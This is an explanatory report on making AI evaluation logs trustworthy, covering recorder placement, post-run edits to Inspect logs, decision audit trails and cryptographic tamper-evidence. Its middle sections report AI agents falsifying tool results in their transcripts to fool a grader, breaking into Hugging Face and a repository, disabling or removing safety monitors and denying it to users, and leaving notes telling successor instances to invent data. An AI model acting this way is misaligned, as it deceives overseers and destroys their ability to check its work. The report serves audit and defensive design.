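### Where the recorder sits

The evaluation framework Inspect records an evaluation from within the program that runs the agent. This program passes text between the model and its tools, so it can log both sides of the exchange. However, if the agent runs a script that contacts 400 websites, the log may contain only one tool call and whatever the script printed. The log also can't show which weights produced the model's replies.

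A recorder inside the agent's environment could log the files and processes that the script used. But it is the easiest recorder for the agent to tamper with, as a later section explains, and its records may be lost with the environment. The Hugging Face investigators apparently lost part of their evidence when containers were reset.

A recorder on the server that runs the model can capture the exact input, the full reasoning and the version of the weights, but not what the tools do. If a faulty program returns a success message to the model for a command that failed, the server's log will contain that message and no evidence of the failure.

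A recorder at the network boundary, where traffic leaves the agent's environment, can log the time, destination and size of each connection. It would record the connections to the 400 websites but not the agent's reasons for making them, and encryption may hide what the agent sent.

An auditor should want at least two of these recorders, under separate control. Suppose the developer deletes the model call in which transcript 217 offers to switch off the monitor. If the auditor runs a gateway that carried 23 requests to the model and the Inspect log now contains 22, the deletion is obvious. But if the developer runs the gateway as well, the same engineer can edit both records, and the second recorder protects mainly against accidents. It does that well. If each recorder misses 2% of events at random, both miss the same event only 0.04% of the time. (Real failures are less independent, since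 one power cut can stop both.)

The auditor also has to match the entries in the two records. According to UK AISI's *Changelog*, since October 2026 Inspect has logged the provider's identifier for each request, even when it doesn't keep the raw request. An auditor who ran the test could pick some of these identifiers at random and ask the developer for the matching server entries. The developer could still invent the entries, but they would have to fit a log it doesn't control.

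Matching entries by time is less reliable, because each machine has its own clock. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway logged the delivery four seconds after the approval. If the gateway's clock had been ten seconds slow, the email would appear to have left six seconds before the approval. Time zones can cause errors of several hours. Links between entries are safer to rely on, where the format has them. In NVIDIA's format for agent logs, every event has an identifier and a field for its parent event's identifier, so an auditor can connect a tool call to the step that produced it even if both timestamps are wrong.

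### What changes after the run

Inspect can run several tests as a set and retry the ones that fail, up to ten times by default. According to UK AISI's *Eval Sets*, once a test succeeds, Inspect deletes the logs of its failed runs unless the engineer disables this. Retries reuse finished attempts, so the deletion mainly removes the record of crashes and unfinished attempts. An auditor may need that record to see whether dangerous attempts ended early.

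The documentation is inconsistent about how far this goes. UK AISI's changelog for 6 October 2026 states that the cleanup now also removes older interrupted logs, while UK AISI's page on errors states that Inspect preserves the logs of crashed tests. An auditor should ask the developer to switch the cleanup off. (Detecting runs that a developer has deliberately withheld is a harder problem, which a later section takes up.)

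Scores can also change after the run, often for good reasons such as a bug in the scorer. Inspect's function for editing scores records the old value, the new value, the time, the editor's name and the reason. But the editor supplies the name, and using the function is optional. UK AISI's documentation also shows how to open a log, change its contents and save it in the same place. A developer could use this method to change 12 dangerous runs to 2 without any edits appearing in the score history. AISI's list of log fields doesn't include a signature. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, an Inspect log on the developer's own computers is therefore grade 1 evidence at best.

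The recording software can also have bugs. Until a fix on 25 October 2026, if an agent's program edited a message after sending it, Inspect's record of what the model had read could change too, so an auditor could have seen an input that the model never received. Three days later, UK AISI released fixes for agent commands that could bypass transcript recording and for incomplete log files that appeared to be empty. Earlier that month, it had fixed a conversion tool that dropped error messages from the logs of failed tests. These bugs are a good reason for auditors to ask for original files rather than converted ones, and to check the version of Inspect given in the log against the list of known bugs. The number of fixes in one month may only mean that AISI maintains the program carefully.

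### Recording decisions as well as runs

Even a perfect log of transcript 217 wouldn't show who read it or who decided to release the model anyway. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single record for both technical events and the decisions people make about them.

In this design, small programs attached to the developer's training, testing and deployment tools send events to a shared log. Each event includes its time and type, the person or system responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Staff add three kinds of event themselves. An approval allows something to go ahead, a risk waiver permits a limited exception to the usual rules, and an attestation formally states something, such as that an evaluation was complete. Each of these includes the reason, any conditions and references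 to supporting documents.

Suppose the developer's policy forbids a release if more than one run in 500 is dangerous, and an evaluation found two. The log might record the evaluation on 14 April, a waiver from a named director on 20 April that relies on a new safety filter, and the release on 22 April. The auditor can check that the waiver came before the release, that it covered the same model, and that the filter was on. If the director had signed the waiver on 25 April, after the release, the staff would have broken their own procedure. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that stricter versions of the format could require an approval before any deployment.

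To investigate why its chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage, for example, a bank would need to know which model, instructions and settings were in use that day and who had approved them. At many organisations this information is scattered across testing tools, configuration files and emails.

Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small Python library to show that the design is practical. When customers use the model, the library stores hashes of their requests and the replies, with at most a short preview. This protects privacy, but it means an auditor can confirm a conversation only if somebody else supplies the text.

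The design has not yet been tried in a working company, and its creators leave open whether auditors would use such records or whether staff would behave differently because of them. They also note that the log shows the order of events but not their causes. The log can miss decisions, because software records technical events automatically but a person has to enter each decision. An auditor can search for releases that have no approval, but if a manager decides in conversation not to investigate transcript 217, there may be no technical event to show that a decision is missing.

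## When the model under test alters its own record

A recorder that works as designed can still produce a false transcript if the agent tampers with what the recorder receives. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, during the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt went to OpenAI to learn how the agents had behaved, but much of their report is about how far they could trust the evidence.

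### Why the agents wanted false transcripts

The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into that way. Soon after finding each other, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could have submitted the right flag without breaking into anything.

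Wijk and colleagues found that the agents held back from submitting the flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grading program would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags. Instead, many spent days looking for ways to make their transcripts look honest. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which most of the participating agents joined to find out how the grader worked.

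At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or around 50% under looser criteria. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the grader, not people. That makes the motive somewhat less worrying, but a person reading the transcript would see the same false entry as the grader.

The agents eventually falsified the results of tool calls in the transcripts OpenAI kept. Later versions of the technique could make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run.

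### What the 7% counts

The investigators found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7.4%. The share of all tool calls that were false must be far lower, because most of the 96 transcripts were extremely long and contained little falsification.

The 7% rate also doesn't apply to OpenAI's agents in general. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, but the investigators' transcripts came almost entirely from the 1,200 or so that used the message board, where agents were passing the technique around. The figure of 96, however, is a minimum, because the AI model the investigators used to search for falsified calls missed several, including some by the agent that had founded the board.

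The report's statement that all the falsification was small in scale describes only the cases the investigators found, which were obvious tests of the technique. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but they say that a sufficiently good forgery might leave no sign in the transcript. They think it unlikely that they missed such forgeries, because they would have expected to also see some that were better than the crude tests but still detectable.

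That argument is reasonable, but the timing weakens it. The agents wanted to use the technique when they submitted their answers, and an agent first published one of the most powerful versions on the morning of 11 July. About 16 hours later, at around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process had killed them. Most of them had probably not submitted anything yet. Some transcripts also break off early. The investigators therefore had the least evidence about the stage at which serious falsification would have been most useful, and they may have seen only tests because the agents ran out of time.

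### How the investigators recognised a false entry

In one transcript, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused. Instead, the command returned at once, and the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". Anyone who understood the command could see that the result was wrong. In another test, the command should have created a file, but the file did not exist afterwards.

The investigators also had evidence from before and after the false entries. An agent had to prepare the falsification with earlier tool calls, which its transcript recorded. Agents discussed the technique on the message board and often described what they were doing in their reasoning. After the "SPOOFTEST" result, the agent noted excitedly in its reasoning that the command had not returned its real output.

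These clues appear only if the agent is careless or open about its tampering. Suppose in transcript 217 the agent switched off the monitor and falsified the next result to read "monitor running". An honest run would contain the same words, so the auditor could not detect the falsification by comparing the command with its result. The auditor would need a record the agent could not alter, such as the monitor's own data, which would stop when the agent switched the monitor off.

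The reasoning text was especially valuable because the agents do not seem to have disguised it. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the grader and found none, although a grader with the full transcript could have read the reasoning too. If OpenAI had supplied only summaries, the investigators would have lost much of their evidence of the agents' intent.

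There are some grounds for treating raw reasoning as evidence more generally. In a progress report, METR (2026) cites information about the design of each company's most capable model, which prevents the model from reasoning through long chains of steps without writing them down. METR also cites the companies' statements that they did not intentionally train the reasoning to look legible, though an outsider can't easily check those statements.

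Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an experiment by OpenAI and several universities on whether models can control their reasoning text when asked. The researchers gave 13 models tasks with extra instructions, such as to avoid certain words while reasoning. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. These low scores are good news for auditors, but the models were older than those in the Hugging Face attack, and avoiding a word on request is a different skill from hiding a plan. A model could also leave out a crucial sentence without changing its style.

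### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators learned of the falsified tool calls only on their third visit, so a report based on the first two would have omitted them.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Message board entries available | How much could they trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Not yet measured |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Authors of 3 out of 15 messages about the attack |
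| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Agents behind 99 out of 100 messages on any subject |

After the first visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader data. They offered to continue without that data if their report could describe the gaps, and OpenAI chose that option because reconstructing the full data would take substantial extra time.

On the second visit, the investigators measured what was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and used AI agents to search the transcripts for each message's author. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only 3. OpenAI searched in more detail and found 6. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the investigators back to examine a larger set.

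This method works because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same activity. OpenAI's original search for signs of the intrusion could easily miss an agent that used different words or a different route. For the third visit, OpenAI selected every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the board's address, from the two models involved and within the agreed dates. An outsider can understand that rule and see what it would leave out.

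The investigators then repeated the test with a fresh sample. They traced 93 of the 100 messages to the exact actions that wrote them, and linked another 6 to agents in the dataset. One message had no identifiable author. (The rows of their results table add up to 101, so they seem to have counted one message twice.) If agents outside the dataset had written 5% of the board's messages, a sample of 100 would contain at most one of theirs only about 4% of the time. This sample alone therefore falls slightly short of supporting the investigators' claim that the dataset included the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity.

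### What was still missing

Some of the agents' transcripts were incomplete. The investigators estimate that they had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Three of the messages in their sample were sent after the sending agent's transcript ended, and two came from periods that a container reset had erased. In both reset cases, the agent later found its own messages on the board and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them.

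The sampling could not measure activity that never reached the board. Agents had also left messages elsewhere in the same software repository and exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages within the repository. The investigators thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen, but they had not checked it carefully. An agent that helped with the attack without using the board would probably be missing from the third batch.

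The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time, and OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times so they could check the method. The estimates relied on tool results, a kind of entry that some agents had falsified, but the investigators discarded times that conflicted with the order of events.

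OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the last week. OpenAI said that it had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July and that no critical steps were missing from the preceding days. It also reported that agents had broken into more of its systems after 13 July, but the investigators had no transcripts of that activity.

### AI agents as readers

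Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 2 million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 111 hours to read one transcript and about 72 working years to read them all. The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. They used the model to search the full dataset for twelve kinds of behaviour, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

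GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models identified in the attack, where it made up about 5% of the agents. OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied both the evidence and roughly $400,000 in free credits for analyzing it.

Wijk and colleagues report that their readers often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description. The first reader did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reader suggested that the first might have made the submission sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it. The investigators saw no sign that either reader was lying, but do not think they would necessarily have noticed if one had been.

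METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes in its tests more than any public model it had evaluated, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. OpenAI's own tests found that the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one coding task in 400. OpenAI's examples included making up research results.

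Twelve searches of 1,300 transcripts require at least 15,600 readings. If readings went seriously wrong at the rate for coding tasks, one in 400, about 39 of them would. Nobody has shown that this rate applies to reading transcripts, but even 39 errors could matter if they fell on the few transcripts with the most important evidence.

Because the investigators relied on AI readers, the negative findings need the most caution, such as the claims that agents rarely tried to deceive people or never managed to edit a stored transcript. If a reader misses something, there is no report for a person to check. The finding that agents falsified some of their tool calls is much safer, because a person can open the transcript and compare the command with the result. Such checks are necessary because the investigators' search for agents that considered alerting humans returned 10 examples, of which only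 3 to 6 were genuine.

An auditor could reduce the problem by giving the same transcripts to a model from a different developer and examining where the two models disagree. People could also read random passages, though a false entry a few words long is easy to miss in 2 million tokens. Wijk and colleagues could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI, and they say they would have more confidence in their findings if the incident were simple enough for people to investigate by hand.

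### Are the developer's own logs safe from the agent?

In the Hugging Face case, many agents edited or deleted logs inside their own containers. OpenAI produced its transcripts by a different mechanism, so these changes did not affect them. In a shorter summary of the findings, Greenblatt confirms that the investigators did not see an agent successfully edit the source of the transcripts between 7 and 13 July.

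Some of the agents got false entries into the transcripts by partly taking over the environment that returned their tool results. OpenAI's software copied those results accurately into the transcripts, so hashing and signing each transcript the moment the run ended would not have exposed the false results.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's grade 1 offers limited protection against the model, because an agent that can't rewrite a log under the provider's control may still be able to supply false material for it. Entries recorded where the model runs, such as its raw reasoning, are harder for it to falsify this way than results returned from its own environment.

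The separation between agents and the developer's servers can also fail. By 13 July, agents had obtained administrator credentials for the repository that held the message board. OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July, so an agent could have edited it before then. The investigators saw agents try to change or delete messages but saw no attempt succeed, and they thought the agents had little reason to alter the board. They concluded that significant alteration was unlikely, though they could not rule it out.

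OpenAI told the investigators that it was running its own searches of the transcripts for severe deception and had so far found nothing notable. It published its own report on the incident the same day the investigators published theirs. They had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their agreed scope. Where both reports rely on the same transcripts, their agreement is little evidence that those transcripts are accurate.

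### Other cases of hidden evidence

Before the Hugging Face attack, METR had collected examples of AI agents hiding evidence. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they actively tried to cover their tracks. In one case, described in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026), a user told an OpenAI agent to do a task with particular software. The agent did it another way and added code that erased evidence of how it had reached its answer.

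METR judged that the agents of February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large unauthorised operation from a company that was actively investigating, but warned that this could change quickly. The 44 incidents cannot establish whether that judgement is correct, because an agent that completely concealed its actions would not appear among them.

In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing ordinary engineering had interfered with the monitoring of their own work. On 3 October, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, an agent that was not supposed to post messages in the company's chat program took this as a reason to switch off safety alerts. The monitor kept recording, but no one received its warnings. The agent truthfully told the researcher that it had sent no messages, but did not mention that it had switched off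 the alerts.

Three days later, another agent removed a monitor while copying code from a different project. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the agent also replaced a test that checked that the monitor was present with one that required it to be absent. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said it had not.

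After the first case, the evidence still existed, though somebody had to look for it, whereas after the second, the migrated software had no monitor to produce any. OpenAI also reported several cases in which a monitored agent launched an unmonitored workload. The launch itself should appear in the agent's record, so an auditor could compare the list of launched workloads with the list of monitored ones.

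Neither October case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, and neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI says it has since updated the automatic reviewer of its coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a documented safety argument about monitoring for each type of workload, and to shut down workloads that don't meet this requirement. It does not yet know whether the agents misunderstood why monitoring mattered or had a tendency to evade it, and says it has no satisfying explanation.

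Agents can also corrupt a record through the notes they write for each other. During a long task, an agent may summarise its work so that a new instance of the model can continue without the full history. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia rejtélyes üzeneteket hagyott az utódainak* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that could not find the data for a financial spreadsheet. In its summary, the agent told the next instance to invent plausible numbers and to mention the problem only if the user asked. When OpenAI searched its training data, it found 27 summaries in which the model urged the next instance to get round its rules. Some of the instructions had no apparent effect, but in at least one case the next instance obeyed. OpenAI says it has fixed the problem.

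An unaltered transcript can still mislead an auditor. If it starts after the summary, it could show an agent filling in a spreadsheet with numbers from its notes, and every entry in the transcript would be authentic. The auditor needs the earlier part of the work to see that there was no data behind those numbers.

### Treating the recorder as a target

Current agents still leave a great deal of evidence behind. Rein argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (METR post, 6 October 2026) that this is why developers have been able to notice recent incidents. In one case the post links to, an agent contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

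But such monitoring helps only if the agent can't subvert it. Rein therefore recommends treating an agent's transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, which in computer security means data that an attacker might have written. The programs that record and display them would then be security-critical. A bug that let an agent's commands bypass the transcript, like the one UK AISI fixed in Inspect in October, would count as a security hole rather than just a logging fault.

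The same caution applies when an AI reads the transcripts, because whatever they contain becomes part of its input. Wijk and colleagues worried that reading about agents working together might make their own reading agents more inclined to collude. A hostile agent could also write instructions to the AI reader into the transcript, so an auditor should prevent the reader from changing any files and check its conclusions against the original text.

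Developers can also test their monitors by asking a person to attack them. METR reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of an AI model and disabled or fooled existing monitors. A skilled person with internal access could therefore defeat those monitors, but the test did not measure how often a model would try or succeed.

To find out how much an AI reader misses, researchers need transcripts in which people have already identified the misbehaviour. METR's MALT is a dataset of manually reviewed transcripts, which Aesop Academy (2026) describes as a companion to METR's research on how well evaluators can observe what an agent is doing. If a reader found 80 of 100 known cases in such a dataset and had the same detection rate on the Hugging Face transcripts, its 96 detections there would imply about 120 real cases, or 9% of those transcripts. If it found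 only half the known cases, the estimate would rise to 192, or about 15%. These figures assume that the missed cases resemble the ones that people have labelled. If a forgery fooled the human reviewers, it would be labelled wrongly, and a reader's failure to catch it would not lower its measured detection rate.

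## Making later changes detectable

Even if no agent has interfered with the recorder and an accurate copy of transcript 217 reaches the developer's disk on 14 April, an engineer can edit the file in May and compute a new hash for it. Cryptographers have known since the early 1990s how to make such an edit detectable. Their methods all require someone outside the company to keep a small piece of data, often 32 bytes.

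### A chain of hashes

An inventor who writes dated entries in a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages can't easily add or remove a page later. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed digital equivalents, one of which makes each entry depend on the one before it.

The simplest form of this idea is a hash chain. If rᵢ is record number i and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, then

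hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

where || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the chain begins with an agreed starting value, h₀. Because h₂ goes into h₃ and h₃ goes into h₄, the last value depends on every record and on their order.

SHA-256 is too laborious to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous value by 37, adds the record and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 500, and the records are the numbers of dangerous runs in four evaluations. For record 2, the previous value is 503 and the record is 12, so 37 × 503 + 12 = 18,623, which gives 623.

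| Record | Original count | Original chain value | Count after the edit | Recomputed chain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 503 | 3 | 503 |
| 2 | 12 | 623 | 2 | 613 |
| 3 | 0 | 051 | 0 | 681 |
| 4 | 5 | 892 | 5 | 202 |

If an engineer changes the 12 to a 2 and leaves the chain values alone, an auditor who recomputes them gets 613 for record 2, where the file has 623. If the engineer corrects that value too, record 3 no longer fits, because 613 leads to 681 instead of 051. To hide the edit, the engineer has to recompute every value up to the last. (The toy function offers no real security. A count of 1,012 would also give 623, whereas finding two records with the same SHA-256 hash is beyond any known computer.)

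*AuditWeave* describes software that records the steps of AI-assisted work in a SHA-256 hash chain. The evaluation used 2,000 tampered logs: 500 with an edited field, 500 with two events in the wrong order, 500 with an event removed and 500 with a forged event added. The software detected all 2,000, which the paper presents as a check on the code because the mathematics already implies the result. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds, and checking 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds, so developers have little reason to object to the added processing time.

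A hash chain alone does not reveal whether events have been removed from its end. A missing event is normally detectable because the next event contains its hash, but no event follows the last one. A developer could delete everything recorded after a chosen point and leave a shorter chain that is still valid.

### Leaving the last value with a witness

The last column of the table is also a valid chain. A developer who holds all the records can produce it immediately, and at *AuditWeave*'s speeds could rebuild a chain of a million records in under a minute. An auditor who first sees the chain in June cannot tell which column came first.

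But if the auditor wrote down 892 in April, a chain that ends in 202 is obviously a different one. The auditor doesn't need the records in April, only the last value and the number of records it covers. For this reason the developer must regularly lodge the latest value with an outside witness. (*AuditWeave* leaves this step to future work.)

The developer can still alter a record freely until it lodges a value covering that record. If it lodges a value only on the last day of each month, records from early in the month can be altered for several weeks. Lodging one every hour shortens that period to at most an hour, and a year of hourly SHA-256 values takes up about 280 kilobytes (8,760 × 32 bytes).

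The witness could be the auditor, a commercial service or the public. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested printing a daily value in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would keep on microfilm. Anyone who wanted to change the value afterwards would have to alter the copies in many libraries.

### Merkle trees

A chain is an inconvenient way to check a single record. To prove that one record belongs to a chain of 1,048,576, a developer has to supply something for every later record. Even if it supplies only a 32-byte hash for each, that averages about 17 megabytes, and the auditor has to recompute half a million links. A Merkle tree does the same job with far less data. Here is one for eight records:

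```
                        h1-8
                    /           \
            h1-4                    h5-8
           /     \                 /     \
      h1-2        h3-4        h5-6        h7-8
      /   \       /   \       /   \       /   \
    h1    h2    h3    h4    h5    h6    h7    h8
    |     |     |     |     |     |     |     |
    r1    r2    r3    r4    r5    r6    r7    r8
```

Each value in the row above the records is the hash of one record, and every value higher up is the hash of the two below it, so h1-2 = H(h1 || h2). The top value, h1-8, is the root. It depends on all eight records, and the developer lodges it with the witness.

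Suppose the auditor holds the root, and the developer sends record 3 along with h4, h1-2 and h5-8. The auditor hashes the record to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h3-4, combines that with h1-2 to get h1-4, and combines that with h5-8. If the result matches the root, record 3 was in the tree when the developer lodged the root. The three hashes the developer sent are called an inclusion proof, and they directly reveal only hashes of the other seven records.

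An inclusion proof grows by one hash each time the number of records doubles. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, adapted such trees to logs that keep growing. They estimate that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a log of 80 million events contains a randomly chosen event. Their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

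A growing log gets a new root whenever the developer adds records, so an auditor needs to check that the new tree still contains the old one. Suppose the log had six records on Monday and has eight on Tuesday. Monday's root was H(h1-4 || h5-6). The developer sends the auditor the hashes h1-4, h5-6 and h7-8. The auditor recomputes Monday's root from the first two hashes and Tuesday's root from all three. If both match the roots the auditor holds, the first six records are the same in both trees. If the developer had edited record 2 overnight, h1-4 would have changed, and no single value of h1-4 would fit both roots.

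This is a consistency proof. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines both kinds of proof step by step and limits a consistency proof to one hash more than the number of levels in the tree. For a log of 1,048,576 records, that means at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. It also adds one byte in front of a record before hashing it and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a record.

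Earlier tree designs were mostly meant for data with an honest author and untrusted storage. Crosby and Wallach assume that the party writing the log might cheat, which is the usual situation in an AI audit. Their design detects tampering only if someone requests the proofs. A developer who knows that nobody will ever check a particular record or root can safely tamper with it, and an auditor who saves a root every hour but never requests a proof will detect nothing.

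Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to delete old events under an agreed rule and then prove that no other events were deleted. This could suit a developer that has promised to erase customers' conversations after a fixed period but must keep records of its safety tests.

### Trusted timestamps

If the auditor is the only witness, a court or regulator has to take the auditor's word for when the root arrived. A timestamping service can provide more neutral evidence. The developer sends the service a hash, and the service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. Haber and Stornetta developed this method to improve on what they called a digital safety deposit box, in which the service would keep a copy of every document. The service can't read a document from its hash, and the signature removes the need for it to store anything.

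A developer could still pay a dishonest service to sign June's file with April's date. To prevent this, Haber and Stornetta proposed that each certificate include details of the previous customer's request, and that each customer learn who came next. To insert a false April certificate, the service would have to change certificates that other customers already hold. It could avoid this only by inventing a series of fake customers long enough to exhaust whoever was checking.

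Their other proposal uses signatures from members of a large group instead of a central service. The document's hash determines which members must sign and date it, so the submitter can't choose friendly witnesses. To cheat, the submitter would have to keep making small changes to the document until its hash selected only accomplices. If a tenth of the group is corrupt and the rule selects 20 witnesses, this takes about 10²⁰ attempts on average. If half the group is corrupt, it takes only about a million, which a laptop could do in seconds, so the rule would need to select many more witnesses.

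Haber and Stornetta thought timestamps would be especially useful for business records. A company produces thousands of documents a day and usually can't tell which will turn out to be incriminating. If it routinely timestamps everything, then by the time it knows which document it would like to change, it is too late to do so undetected. This works less well for safety evaluations, because staff may see a bad score within minutes of the end of a run. The software should therefore submit the hash for timestamping before anyone sees the score.

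Timestamps alone cannot stop a developer from preparing two versions of a transcript and choosing between them later. The service will sign any hash, so in April the developer could timestamp both the original transcript 217 and a doctored one, and in June produce whichever it preferred. Both certificates would be genuine, because a timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain date but not that it was the only version. The auditor can prevent this by agreeing in advance to accept only one root for each hour, from a single numbered series.

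### Stolen keys

Signatures are reliable only if the signing key stays secret. A thief who steals the developer's key in June can sign an invented transcript and date it 14 April, which puts the real April signatures in doubt too. A developer that regretted signing transcript 217 might also falsely report a theft to cast doubt on its signature.

Bayer and colleagues point out that a timestamp solves this problem if it covers the document and the signature together. If the timestamp is older than the theft of the signing key, only the key's rightful owner could have made the signature.

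The same approach protects old timestamps when a hash function becomes weak. Somebody applies a new timestamp, using a stronger function, before the old function fails. The new timestamp must cover both the document and the old certificate. If a forger can find two documents with the same old hash, the old certificate fits both, and renewing it alone doesn't show which document it was for. Haber and Stornetta originally suggested renewing only the certificate, but corrected this a year later in a paper with Bayer.

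Another defence is to destroy each key after use. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log for a machine that an intruder might take over. The machine starts with a secret key and gives a copy to a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the key to compute an authentication code for the first entry, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the original. It repeats this for every entry. Because the hash can't be reversed, an intruder who seizes the machine after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but can't work out any earlier key. The trusted computer can compute all 500 earlier keys from its copy of the first and check every code. The intruder can still delete old entries, but can't replace them with forgeries that pass this check.

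This would be useful against an AI agent that breaks into a logging server, as some of OpenAI's agents broke into its repository in July. It is much less useful against the developer. If the developer set up the server and kept a copy of the first key, it can compute every later key and rewrite any entry. The method also does not protect entries written after a break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine logs.

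How much of a log an intruder can spoil depends on how often the machine sends it somewhere safer. Schneier and Kelsey say the designer can adjust this frequency. A machine that might be compromised every minute should send its entries out at least every minute, and one that rarely faces attack can wait longer. They also mention Cliff Stoll's low-tech solution of attaching a printer to a networked computer, so that an intruder on the network could not erase the printed log.

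### Different histories for different people

So far the auditor and the regulator have been looking at the same log, but a developer could show each of them a different one, which is known as a split view. Record 2 would show 12 dangerous runs in the auditor's log and 2 in the regulator's. Each log would be a correct Merkle tree with its own root, so the developer could give each reader valid inclusion and consistency proofs for years. Neither reader would notice the difference until they compared roots.

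The design of Certificate Transparency had to account for this possibility. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certification authority vouches for the site's identity. If an authority mistakenly issues a certificate for the bank's address to a fraudster, the browser will accept it, and the bank may never find out.

Certificate Transparency makes these certificates public by having authorities submit them to logs built as Merkle trees. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set time, and browsers can refuse certificates without one. If the operator fails to add the certificate, the signed timestamp is evidence that it broke the promise. Anybody can run a monitor, a program that downloads every new entry, recomputes the root and looks for names of interest. The bank's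 monitor would find the fraudster's certificate in the log.

According to Laurie and colleagues, a fraudulent certificate could be in use for up to twice the promised time before monitors can see it, or two days if the promised time were 24 hours. They also accept that an operator can defeat these checks by showing different versions of a log to different people. They propose that users compare the roots they have received, a practice called gossip, but they leave the details out of the standard and say that users must meanwhile treat each log as a trusted third party.

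Witnesses automate the comparison. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness receives each new root, asks for a consistency proof from the last root it signed, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Its first signature on a log is weak evidence of consistency because it has no earlier root to compare. One honest witness is enough to show that the log has only grown across the roots that witness has seen. Readers can rule out a split view by accepting a root only if enough of the witnesses have signed it.

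The number of signatures a root should need depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. If there are M witnesses and a root needs N signatures, two conflicting roots need 2N signatures between them, so at least 2N − M witnesses must sign both. With five witnesses and a simple majority of three, only one witness has to sign both, so a single corrupt witness might be enough to get conflicting roots accepted. Requiring four signatures raises that number to three, but then two offline witnesses can block the log.

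Transparency.dev describes a network of 15 small open-source devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, held by custodians around the world. If readers required signatures from 10 of the 15, two conflicting versions of a log could both be accepted only if at least five devices signed both. This protection assumes the devices fail independently, but one team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. Transparency.dev wants more organisations to run witnesses for this reason.

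The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda notes that newer logs protect better against split views than Certificate Transparency does, and that their users check inclusion proofs instead of relying on the operator's promise. In these logs, the same party writes the entries and runs the log. This is closer to the position of an AI developer, which would normally write and log its own transcripts.

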